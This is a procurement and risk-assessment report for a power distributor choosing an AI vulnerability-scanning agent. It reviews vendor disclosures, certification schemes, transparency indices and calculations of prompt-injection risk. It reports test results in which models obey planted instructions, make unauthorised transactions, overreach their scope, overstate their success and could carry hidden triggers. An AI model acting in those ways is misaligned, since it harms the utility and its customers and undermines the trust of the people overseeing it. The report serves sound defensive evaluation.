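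TAIRC argues that a buyer should not credit human oversight unless the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to intervene. An engineer who approves 60 patches in a four-hour afternoon has four minutes for each. An agent reviewed that quickly is, in practice, close to unsupervised, so the distributor should either demand the fuller package or limit the number of patches.

A complete set of documents doesn't justify letting an agent do every task unsupervised. The agencies' examples of actions that need human approval include system resets, outbound network traffic and deletion of critical records. Changing relay settings would also need approval, however good the agent's test results. The highest level of autonomy suits small, reversible jobs, such as closing duplicate alerts.

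### What vendors can disclose in confidence

Vendors object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Both objections have some merit, but neither applies to most of what the distributor needs.

Developers have the strongest case for trade secrecy over their training data. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest developers treat their data and the lineage of their models as trade secrets, so these entries will often be missing for the most widely used models. They recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the entry. This gap is usually tolerable for a vulnerability scanner, because the distributor can judge whether the agent follows instructions planted in a log entry without knowing which websites the developer trained it on.

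If one fact about the data or the supply chain does matter, for example because the distributor is barred from using components from certain countries, the vendor can attest to that fact alone. Friedman and Leiserson suggest attestations, certifications or outside assessments. They acknowledge that relying on a vendor's own word is risky, but think contract law and the law on false claims can reduce the risk if the requirements are clear enough. The statement therefore has to be specific enough to be false, such as "customer data goes only to the two models listed" rather than "we take data protection seriously".

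The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies to the wording of a successful jailbreak or the exact rules of a filter, but not to counts, testing hours or retest results. Attackers will try prompt injection whether or not the vendor discloses a failure rate, but a distributor needs that rate to decide how tightly to isolate the agent.

For sensitive material, TAIRC recommends confidential annexes, controlled testing environments, independent assessors and narrow audit rights. For example, the integrator might let an engineer from the distributor read the system instructions on the integrator's premises without taking a copy. This works well for short documents, but a controlled testing environment takes more work because someone from the distributor has to design the tests and spend days running them. TAIRC also notes that federal guidance advises agencies to avoid demanding model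 weights where practicable, and a utility would have no use for them.

If the distributor signs a confidentiality agreement that forbids sharing the test results with anyone, it can't give them to its insurer, its regulator or another utility considering the same product. The agreement should name the people who may see the documents, including any outside specialist the distributor hires to interpret them.

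### What conventional certificates establish

A vendor that has no test results for its agent may offer a security certificate instead. The certificate is worth having because the integrator may hold a list of every known weakness in the distributor's network. But it covers the company and its systems, and auditors don't normally test how an AI agent behaves.

| Scheme | What it establishes | What it leaves open about the agent |
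|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, an auditor's report under rules set by the American accountancy body AICPA | Whether the company's controls, such as those over staff access, are suitably designed; a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period | Whether the agent follows hostile instructions |
| ISO/IEC 27001, certified by accredited bodies | Whether the company has a system for managing information security risks | Whether the agent stays within scope |
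| ISO/IEC 42001, certified by accredited bodies | Whether the company has a system for managing its AI, with policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether that system has produced a reliable agent |
| FedRAMP, run by the US government | Whether a cloud service meets federal security requirements | Whether a model on that service is fit for the task |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misread, because its title mentions artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI and doesn't set a pass mark for an agent. A company could assess an agent that breaks its limits in 5% of tests, record the risk, have a manager accept it and still keep its certificate. TAIRC says security authorisations similarly don't cover whether a model is accurate or appropriate for a particular use.

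The distributor should ask for the full SOC 2 report and check its scope. A security company may have had a SOC 2 report on its alert console for years and then added an agent that runs on another cloud service. The report might not cover the agent's logs or the staff who can read them.

### Certificates for AI agents

The best-known attempt to fill this gap is AIUC-1, which its promoters present as a SOC 2 for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, reviews the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter.

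According to the auditing firm Sensiba, AIUC issues a certificate only after an accredited auditor has reviewed production code, configuration and logs, and the agent has faced thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba has provisional accreditation and sells these audits, so it has an interest in praising them. If its description is accurate, the scheme comes much closer to answering the distributor's questions than any of the conventional ones. Thousands of prompts are also enough to detect fairly rare failures, if the prompts resemble what the agent will encounter at a utility.

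AIUC's financial interests are the main reason for caution. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites fellow commentator Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

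AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is reasonable, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. If another insurer carries most of the risk, or the policy has a low limit, a blackout could cost the distributor far more than it costs AIUC. A buyer can ask how much of the risk AIUC carries and what the policy limit is.

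Other organisations support the scheme, but their support does not remove the conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies already listed in its public STAR registry display an AIUC-1 trustmark there. This makes a certificate easier to find but does not provide a second assessment of the agent. The certification company BSI offers a service that combines adversarial testing with an audit, described in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

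Some weakness may be hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways to enforce security standards on AI developers. Their employer, RAND, funded the work from its own income and from donations, including from Open Philanthropy. Of the three compliance schemes they considered, they expected an industry-led certificate to have the weakest incentives, and probably more lenient requirements, because companies must choose to join. They also expected industry's involvement to make the standards more practical. An authorisation scheme for federal suppliers could be stricter, but only for developers that wanted government business. All of these schemes concern how well a developer protects its models and systems, so even the strictest would not answer the distributor's questions about the agent's behaviour.

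The distributor can accept an AIUC-1 report as part of the product's test results if the scope matches. A report on the integrator's customer-service chatbot, for example, isn't evidence about its patching agent. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor decide which agent to certify. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social harm with documents alone.

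### Getting the documents without much bargaining power

techUK's workshop also found that vendors' disclosures are largely inadequate and that buyers lack the leverage or the knowledge to demand more. The law firm Lewis Silkin reaches a similar view of the largest suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Global Legal Insights new chapter on AI procurement is now out* (2026) states that large providers of language models rarely negotiate. A regional distributor is unlikely to get a private report out of OpenAI by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

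The distributor has a better chance of getting documents from the integrator, which can supply all or part of eight of the eleven items. The integrator wants to sell to utilities, so it has more to lose by refusing, especially if several distributors ask for the same documents. The distributor can also offer something in return, such as wider permissions once the missing results arrive. Its bargaining power is greatest before it signs the contract, so it should put the list in the invitation to bid and score the answers.

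Several distributors could share the cost of an assessment, with one specialist reading the system card, questioning the integrator and running a common set of prompt-injection tests. Government testing is not a substitute, because AISI does not assess a model's effects on particular organisations or deployments, as Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* explains. A shared assessment can cover the model, the product and the vendor's record, but each distributor would have to check its own permissions and connections. The assessment would go out of date for everyone as soon as the integrator changed the model.

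Buyers gain bargaining power when they purchase together. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), which works on public procurement, reports that central agencies in the United States and elsewhere now negotiate AI contracts for all government departments. According to its *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, Australia has put model contract clauses in its government's online marketplace, so that buyers see them while they are buying. A utilities' association could do the same with the list of eleven items, so that members don't each have to write their own.

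The disadvantage is that a central buyer's mistake can affect every member. If it accepts a vague statement of configuration, every member is left with the same gap, and a flaw in the chosen product affects them all at once. Buyers also don't automatically learn from each other's purchases. TAIRC cites a Government Accountability Office review of 13 AI purchases at four US federal agencies, which found in April 2026 that the agencies were not yet systematically collecting the lessons they had learned. A purchasing group should therefore record what each vendor refused to provide and which tests its product failed, and its members' confidentiality agreements should allow them to contribute to that record.

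## When the vendor publishes little or nothing

A vendor that doesn't supply a document may never have written it, may still be writing it, or may be keeping it private. The distributor needs to find out which, because it can't negotiate access to a test report that doesn't exist.

### Five kinds of gap

According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published safety framework. The institute also urged Mistral, Europe's leading developer, to publish a full framework. Asking the vendor again won't produce a framework, so either somebody has to run the tests or the distributor has to limit what the product can do.

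Vendors sometimes publish a system card only after releasing the model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to *Grok 4*, a page in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model had no system card. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company, by then also known as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Forkast, a trade news site, wrote that this model also came without a card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists, so either the company published it later or Forkast missed it. A buyer can usually wait for a late card, or start by giving the tool a copy of some code and withhold wider permissions until the card appears.

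A card may also describe a different model or configuration from the one the buyer will use. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company tested dual-use capabilities, the skills that can help attackers as well as defenders, on a near-release version of the model and ran the other safety tests on the final version. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company judges the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its own service. That judgment doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable when an integrator connects the model to a utility's code. Meta wrote a separate report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a version that coordinates several agents on one problem. Mismatches like these call for testing whatever differs, which takes less work than starting again.

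If an integrator won't name its model, the distributor can't match any public document to the product. These refusals happen in private sales talks, so public cases are hard to find. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, are a partial example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Breeze supports only OpenAI models and selects among them automatically, so a customer may know the developer but not which system card to read. An integrator that considers the model's name a trade secret can disclose it under a confidentiality agreement.

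Finally, the evidence may exist but be secret. HubSpot reports that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A confidentiality agreement could let the distributor see these too. Even under such an agreement, the developer may have no right to share results from the US government's classified benchmark for cyber capability. The distributor should treat those results as if they did not exist.

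### How common the gaps are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers contacted 23 companies. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 developers.

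The drop occurred partly because the researchers made the test harder by changing the indicators and raising the standard for several. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Many of the indicators also have little to do with a security purchase. OpenAI and Google scored zero on basic information such as a model's size and architecture, although both publish safety results that the distributor would find more useful.

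The agent index covers products closer to what the distributor is buying. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the findings. Only four companies made substantive comments. Each agent had eight fields for safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 fields, 135 were empty, and the share was 66% among agents for business workflows. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had a system card of their own. Certificates were much easier to find, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard.

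Those figures cover only public information, so a company that shares test results privately with customers would still have empty fields. The researchers also left out agents built for a single domain, which would exclude many security tools. Such tools may have better documentation because their customers know what to ask for, or worse because their makers are smaller.

Even a published framework may commit the developer to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practices already found among its competitors.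 The study measured written commitments rather than conduct, and several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks.

### What individual developers do now

A developer's reputation can be out of date, making its current practice look better or worse than it is. xAI got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July grades, but it produced a model card on time for its next model, Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the same date for the model's EU market release.

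More than half of the card's 40 pages cover capabilities such as coding, office work and engineering design, while three cover cybersecurity. The contents list has no heading for prompt injection or unauthorised actions, the two kinds of failure that most concern the distributor. On 17 August, five days after publishing the card, the company corrected the results of several tests, including HackerBench, one of its four cyber tests, so earlier readers needed to read the card again. The company states that the model is not for autonomous high-stakes decisions in safety-critical systems without appropriate human oversight. A vendor that proposes to let Grok 4.6 change relay settings unsupervised would be acting against the developer's advice.

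A company may not follow the safety framework it publishes. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of the safety policy it had published only that August. In another framework, issued on 31 December, xAI (2025) describes measuring tendencies such as deception and acknowledges that it is still working towards more realistic test environments.

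Meta also publishes more than its D+ grade might suggest. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) discloses that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, and argues that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta released version 1.3 in September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A distributor offered that version should ask for a report on 1.3 and not accept the one for 1.1.

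| Developer | Safety framework | Other evidence of its practice |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Published; latest dated December 2025 | Card for Grok 4.6 on release day in August 2026 |
| Meta | Published | Separate reports for several Muse Spark versions |
| Mistral | The Future of Life Institute urged it to publish a full one | No points for basic model information in Stanford CRFM's 2025 index |
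| DeepSeek | None, according to the Future of Life Institute | 32 points out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's 2025 index |
| Moonshot | Outside the Future of Life Institute's index | Public information in one of eight safety fields, according to Staufer and colleagues |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Sources disagree | Answered the Future of Life Institute's survey |
| Xiaomi | Outside the Future of Life Institute's index | Outside Stanford CRFM's index too |

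Reviewers can disagree about whether a vendor has published a safety framework, so a buyer should ask for the document itself. Staufer and colleagues counted Z.ai as the only Chinese company in their sample with a published safety or trust framework, while the Future of Life Institute found none. The two reviews may have counted different kinds of document. The institute considers Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese competitors but still gives it a D-. The institute's grades also cover matters such as military use and plans for superintelligence, so they are a poor guide to whether a vulnerability scanner stays within scope.

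Xiaomi's absence from both indices is not evidence for or against its models. The distributor would have to look for a card on Xiaomi's download page for the exact version, and ask the integrator what it tested.

### What silence proves

There is a simple argument that a vendor's silence should worry a buyer a great deal. Vendors with good test results would publish them to win customers. Those with average results would then publish too, to avoid being grouped with worse vendors, until only those with the worst results stayed quiet.

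The argument works only if the vendor has results, publishing them takes little work and customers notice when they are missing. A start-up may never have run the tests. Publishing takes staff time, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that the scores partly measure effort. Attendees at techUK's workshop heard that buyers rarely ask for model cards, so a vendor may lose few sales by having none.

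Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, helps to put a size on the inference:

odds of a bad product after silence = odds before × P(silent | bad) / P(silent | good)

Here "bad" means that the product would fail the distributor's tests. Suppose the distributor initially puts the chance of this at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of start-ups with bad products publish nothing, but so do 80% of those with good products, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and the chance rises to 22%. Large developers have the staff to test and publish, so fewer of them may stay silent. If 60% of those with bad products do and only 30% of those with good ones do, the odds double and the chance rises to 33%. These percentages are invented, but silence is more informative when a company with a good product would normally have published test results.

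A lack of published failures is not evidence that a product is safe. It would be only if vendors of good products were more likely to stay quiet than vendors of bad ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. The vendor's silence therefore gives the distributor no reason to lower its starting estimate of 20%, which isn't reassuring either.

The distributor can learn more by asking a narrow question, such as whether anyone has tested the agent with instructions hidden in log files. "No" is a useful answer because the distributor then knows that somebody still has to run that test. If the vendor says it has results but refuses to share them even in confidence, the distributor has more reason for suspicion than it had when it found nothing published.

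### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It may have few safeguards to begin with, and a user can train away its refusals. The developer can't monitor what happens on someone else's computers, suspend a dangerous account or stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the integrator doesn't supply these protections, the distributor has to.

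A developer can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. In the 2025 transparency index, open-weight developers scored better on average than closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta ranked in the bottom half.

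Government testers have found both security weaknesses and considerable capability. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models it tested to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. This result matters more than any coding score for a tool that reads an intruder's files. A buyer might want confirmation, because the model is old and CAISI belongs to a US department that promotes American industry. The weights are public, so an independent laboratory can repeat such a test on the same model without asking DeepSeek.

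AISI estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Mozilla puts the lag in general capability at about four months. This small gap means an open-weight model may be good enough to review the distributor's billing code. It also means attackers can soon run models nearly as capable as the best closed ones, with no developer monitoring their use.

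A large advantage of buying an open-weight model is that the distributor can test the exact files it will run and record their hash to detect any later change. It can also keep that version as long as it likes and run it on a computer with no internet connection, so nobody outside can change the model, read the prompts or withdraw access. With a closed model, the distributor has to rely on the vendor's assurances for most of this.

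Most of the advantage disappears if the integrator runs the model on its own cloud service, because the distributor no longer controls the files. A frozen version also keeps its weaknesses, so the distributor has to find and test a replacement if researchers discover a new way to manipulate the model. Tests can also miss behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a particular trigger. Cutting off internet access stops such a model from sending data out, but it could still overlook a flaw or propose a harmful patch.

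### What can stand in for missing evidence

The substitutes below are ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The last two provide no evidence, but they limit the harm from not having it.

| Substitute | Gaps it can close | Gaps it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Unnamed model; commercial secrets; a late card, if the vendor shares a draft | Tests that nobody ran; classified findings |
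| Commissioned test | Missing or late results; a card for another configuration | An unnamed model, unless the integrator cooperates; classified findings |
| Buyer's own test | A card for another configuration; part of the gap left by missing results | Rare failures; an unnamed model |
| Evidence about the underlying model | A missing or late developer's card, if others have tested the model | An unnamed model; anything the integrator changed |
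| Isolation and fewer permissions | None | All of them |
| Refusal to buy | None | All of them |

Private disclosure comes first because the developer and integrator may have thousands of test runs and a record of real incidents, which no outsider could reproduce. The vendor still chooses what to show, but the distributor can reduce this problem by asking for every test of a given kind, including abandoned ones, and having an executive sign a statement that the set is complete.

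A commissioned test lets the distributor, rather than the vendor, choose the questions. A specialist firm could attack the agent with hostile log entries and support tickets on a copy of the distributor's systems, even if the developer has published nothing. The firm needs the integrator's written permission, a separate account and the exact version on offer. It also needs the right to report its findings to the distributor without the vendor's approval. If the integrator won't name the model, the results describe the product only as it was during the test, and the distributor can't know whether the same model is still running a month later.

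The distributor's own test is smaller but uses the systems the distributor knows best. If its engineers run 60 realistic tasks and see no serious failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. That could be enough for an agent whose patches an engineer reviews, but not for one that acts alone. Many buyers will rely on such tests. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) observes that limited access to models makes testing during integration and monitoring afterwards more important.

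Evidence about the underlying model can come from someone other than its developer. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models and tests them itself. It states on its Grok 4 page that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated for the same service and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. A cloud host has a commercial reason not to discourage customers, so an unfavourable result like this is fairly credible. The result doesn't show how an integrator's agent behaves, since the integrator may have added filters or given the model more tools, but it is a good reason to test those additions before relying on them.

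When there is too little evidence to judge an agent's risks, the distributor can give it fewer permissions. A poorly documented agent that reads a copy of the billing code on a disconnected computer can't attack a supplier or open a firewall. It can still miss a serious flaw or suggest a patch that creates one, so an engineer still needs to check its work.

Refusing to buy avoids the agent's risks, but the distributor's existing flaws remain while attackers' tools improve. Refusing makes sense when the vendor insists on wide permissions and won't supply evidence, or when the distributor has no one to review the agent's output. In those cases, a conventional scanner or a week of a consultant's time may be a better purchase.

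### Whether strict demands favour the largest developers

Small suppliers can fairly complain that a long list of required documents favors companies with large safety teams. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with public information in all eight safety fields. Almost all the agents already depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Buyers who accept only products with long system cards will strengthen that dependence, and a fault or government order affecting one developer could interrupt many utilities' tools at once.

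Company size doesn't fully explain how much vendors disclose, though. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, while the five leading companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years. This suggests smaller companies can disclose more when their customers care. But describing a model's training is cheaper than running thousands of hostile tests, so the example doesn't fully answer the complaint.

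The distributor can ease the burden by asking for evidence rather than a particular document. A start-up without a system card could let the distributor's engineers test its agent for a week, and an open-weight model could go through the same tests as a closed one. TAIRC suggests that small public agencies share evaluation facilities, run controlled pilots, narrow the intended use or have the vendor support the testing. It also warns against using proportionality as an excuse to omit a whole class of evidence.

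The distributor should make fewer concessions to a small supplier as the agent gains authority. The supplier could begin with an isolated copy of the code and earn wider permissions as its results accumulate. If it can't afford the testing needed for unsupervised changes to live systems, the distributor should not give it that work, because a faulty relay setting would cut off the same homes whoever built the agent. Some small companies will lose business, as will some of the largest if they offer only their reputation and a system card for a different model.

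## Turning the evidence into a deployment decision

System cards, outside tests and the distributor's own trials all provide failure rates. To decide whether to switch an agent on, the distributor also needs to know how often the agent will face the situation in question, who might catch a mistake and how much harm it would do.

### The procedure

The steps below correspond to outcomes in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not intend it as a checklist or a fixed sequence, so the order of the steps and their matching to outcomes are suggestions.

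| Step | What the distributor does | Closest outcome in NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the boundary | Lists everything the agent can read, change and run | Map 3.3: specify the scope of use |
| 2. Set a tolerance | Writes down how much loss it can accept | Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerance |
| 3. List loss scenarios | Describes each way the tool could cause or fail to prevent harm | Map 5.1: identify impacts, with their likelihood and size |
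| 4. Estimate each one | Gives a number or a range, and records what it can't measure | Measure 1.1: start with the most significant risks |
| 5. Weigh the evidence | Adjusts published rates for differences from its own case | Measure 2.3 and 2.5: test in similar conditions; document limits |
| 6. Add safeguards | Counts its own approvals, isolation and fallback arrangements | Map 3.5 and Measure 2.6: human oversight; safe failure |
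| 7. Decide permissions | Allows, limits or refuses each kind of action | Manage 1.1: decide whether deployment should proceed |
| 8. Name a risk owner | Has one executive accept what remains | Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility |

The boundary has to include what the agent could reach as well as what it is meant to use. If the agent can log in to the billing server, the control room is also inside the boundary until somebody changes the password the two share.

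The distributor should decide how much risk it will tolerate before it estimates any risk, because a team that has spent four months choosing a product will find it easy to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. NIST leaves the level of tolerance to each organisation, so two utilities could reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence.

NIST also expects an initial go/no-go decision after the mapping work, before detailed measurement. If the vendor insists on direct access to relay settings and the distributor has no manual fallback, the distributor can reject the proposal at that point without paying for tests.

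NIST is writing guidance that fits security agents more closely, but little of it is ready. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September. NIST proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the only overlay text there was an outline for predictive AI, which doesn't cover an agent that writes patches.

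A planned version of the framework for critical infrastructure is also at an early stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives autonomous incident-response agents as an example of what it might cover, and lists deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. Language-model agents aren't naturally deterministic, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may act differently when given prompts that appear identical. The distributor would have to get that predictability from ordinary equipment around the agent, such as a controller that rejects any relay setting outside fixed limits.

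### Loss scenarios and a formula

For each scenario, the distributor can estimate:

expected events per year = opportunities × failure rate × share not caught

expected annual loss = expected events per year × consequence of each event

An opportunity is an occasion on which the failure could happen. The share not caught is the proportion of failures that get past every later safeguard.

| Loss scenario | Opportunities to count | Possible source of a failure rate | What might catch it |
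|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its scope | Tasks a year | Simulated work in the system card; decoys in a trial | Human approval; credentials that work nowhere else |
| The agent obeys a prompt injection | Hostile inputs a year | Published injection tests; planted instructions in a trial | Human approval; blocked outgoing traffic |
| An attacker takes over the vendor or an account | Years of use | Incident histories, but mostly judgement | Short-lived credentials; alerts on unusual activity |
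| The agent misses a serious flaw | Serious flaws in the systems it scans | A trial on code with known flaws | A second scanner; an occasional manual test |
| The service pauses when staff need it | Incidents in which staff rely on it | Replays of past incidents | A manual procedure that staff have practised |

How many chances a failure has to occur can matter more than how alarming it sounds. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, the monitor raised a serious flag for GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of tasks. If the distributor's agent behaved the same way over 5,000 tasks a year, it would overreach seriously about three times, even if nobody attacked it. The distributor's work differs from OpenAI's, so the estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to spend the whole assessment on prompt injection.

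No test gives a rate for break-ins at the vendor. The distributor could try assuming one break-in every 20 years, then one every 100, and see whether its decision changes. If it does, the distributor should reduce the damage a break-in could do, since it can't narrow the estimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving the agent credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, which would leave an intruder with less to steal.

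The formula treats failures one at a time, but some losses come from combinations of events. The agencies recommend analyzing these with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts with a loss, such as a blackout, and asks which commands could lead to it if given, withheld or given at the wrong moment. An otherwise harmless restart command may be dangerous while an engineer is working on the backup relay, even if the agent, the relay and the engineer all do what they should.

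### Four discounts on a published rate

A buyer may need to adjust a published failure rate if it describes a different version, configuration or task from their own, or if the tester was not independent. OpenAI's own results give some idea of how large these adjustments can be.

A product that falls back from Astra to an older model needs a separate estimate of prompt-injection risk for the requests that the older model handles. In OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, an 18-fold difference between one flagship and the next. The gap was much smaller within a generation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

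In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, which included opportunities to make unauthorised transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 38.0% of runs without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%, respectively. If the integrator has replaced OpenAI's instructions, the distributor should start its risk assessment from the rate without the policy.

In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing job finds a simulated message board whose posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, nearly 14 times its rate in the ordinary injection test. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, and Astra never followed the instructions. But the Sol result shows that one model's rate can vary greatly with the form of the hostile text.

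OpenAI's 0.21% is not an independent result, because it comes from the automated attacker that OpenAI also trained Astra against. Gray Swan's figure was an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.085, and *p* is about 0.6%, or about three times OpenAI's figure. The true average is probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. At the extreme, if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average would be 8.5%. OpenAI also charts the result for a single attempt, which an assessor should use instead of this calculation. The two tests used different attacks, so the tester's independence can't explain the whole gap.

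The distributor should decide which of the four adjustments apply, because multiplying them all together would raise Astra's 0.21% to nearly 800%, which is impossible. If it has tested the exact product on its own material, it may need none. Otherwise it can run the estimate with the published rate and again with a rate ten times higher, and check whether the decision changes. The factor of ten is a judgement, but it falls within the range of differences that OpenAI's results show.

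### An invented example: 200 hostile inputs a year

Suppose the distributor's scanning agent runs on Astra and reads logs, support tickets and code. In a year, it encounters 200 inputs that contain hostile instructions. An engineer must approve any change the agent proposes, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The distributor, the 200 inputs and the 90% are invented, and only the failure rates have a source.

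At OpenAI's published rate, the expected number of successful injections is 200 × 0.0021 = 0.42 a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0021)^200, or about 34%. With approval, the expected number falls to 0.042 and the chance to about 4%.

| Failure rate assumed | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected successes with approval | Chance with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
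| 0.21%, from OpenAI's test | 0.42 | 34% | 0.042 | 4% |
| 0.6%, derived from Gray Swan's result | 1.2 | 69% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 2.1%, ten times OpenAI's rate | 4.2 | 99% | 0.42 | 34% |

Before accounting for approval, a resistance rate of 99.79% still leaves a one-in-three chance of a successful attack each year. If the true attack success rate is ten times the implied 0.21%, approval only reduces the yearly risk to one in three.

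The percentages in the table assume that the 200 inputs succeed or fail independently, but real attacks come in batches. If the inputs arrived as ten campaigns of 20 near-identical messages, and each campaign either worked completely or failed completely, the chance of a successful attack at the published rate would fall to about 2%. The expected number of successes would still be 0.42, because a campaign that worked would succeed 20 times. The distributor would therefore see no successful attacks in most years and at least 20 in a rare bad year.

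A test average may also be a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. An attacker with access to the same product can rehearse in private, discard the messages that don't work and send the distributor only one that does. The product will fail on that message close to 100% of the time, whatever its average failure rate over thousands of test prompts. The average is probably a better guide to the risk from routine hostile text that criminals scatter across the internet.

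The 90% figure for approval is the weakest in the example, because an engineer who reads the agent's summary but not the change may catch far fewer. Engineers often depend on that summary, and an instruction that deceives the model may also lead it to write a persuasive explanation for them. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the monitor raised a low-severity flag for Astra in 13.62% of tasks. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of such flags.

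### What the same evidence supports

The consequence of a successful injection depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The dollar figures below are invented too. The distributor will accept an expected loss of up to $150,000 a year from this scenario, and at most a 1-in-200 chance each year that it causes a blackout.

| Permission | Expected events a year | Average consequence | Expected annual loss | Loss at ten times the rate |
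|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read isolated copies and report | 0.42 | $10,000, to repeat a spoiled review | $4,200 | $42,000 |
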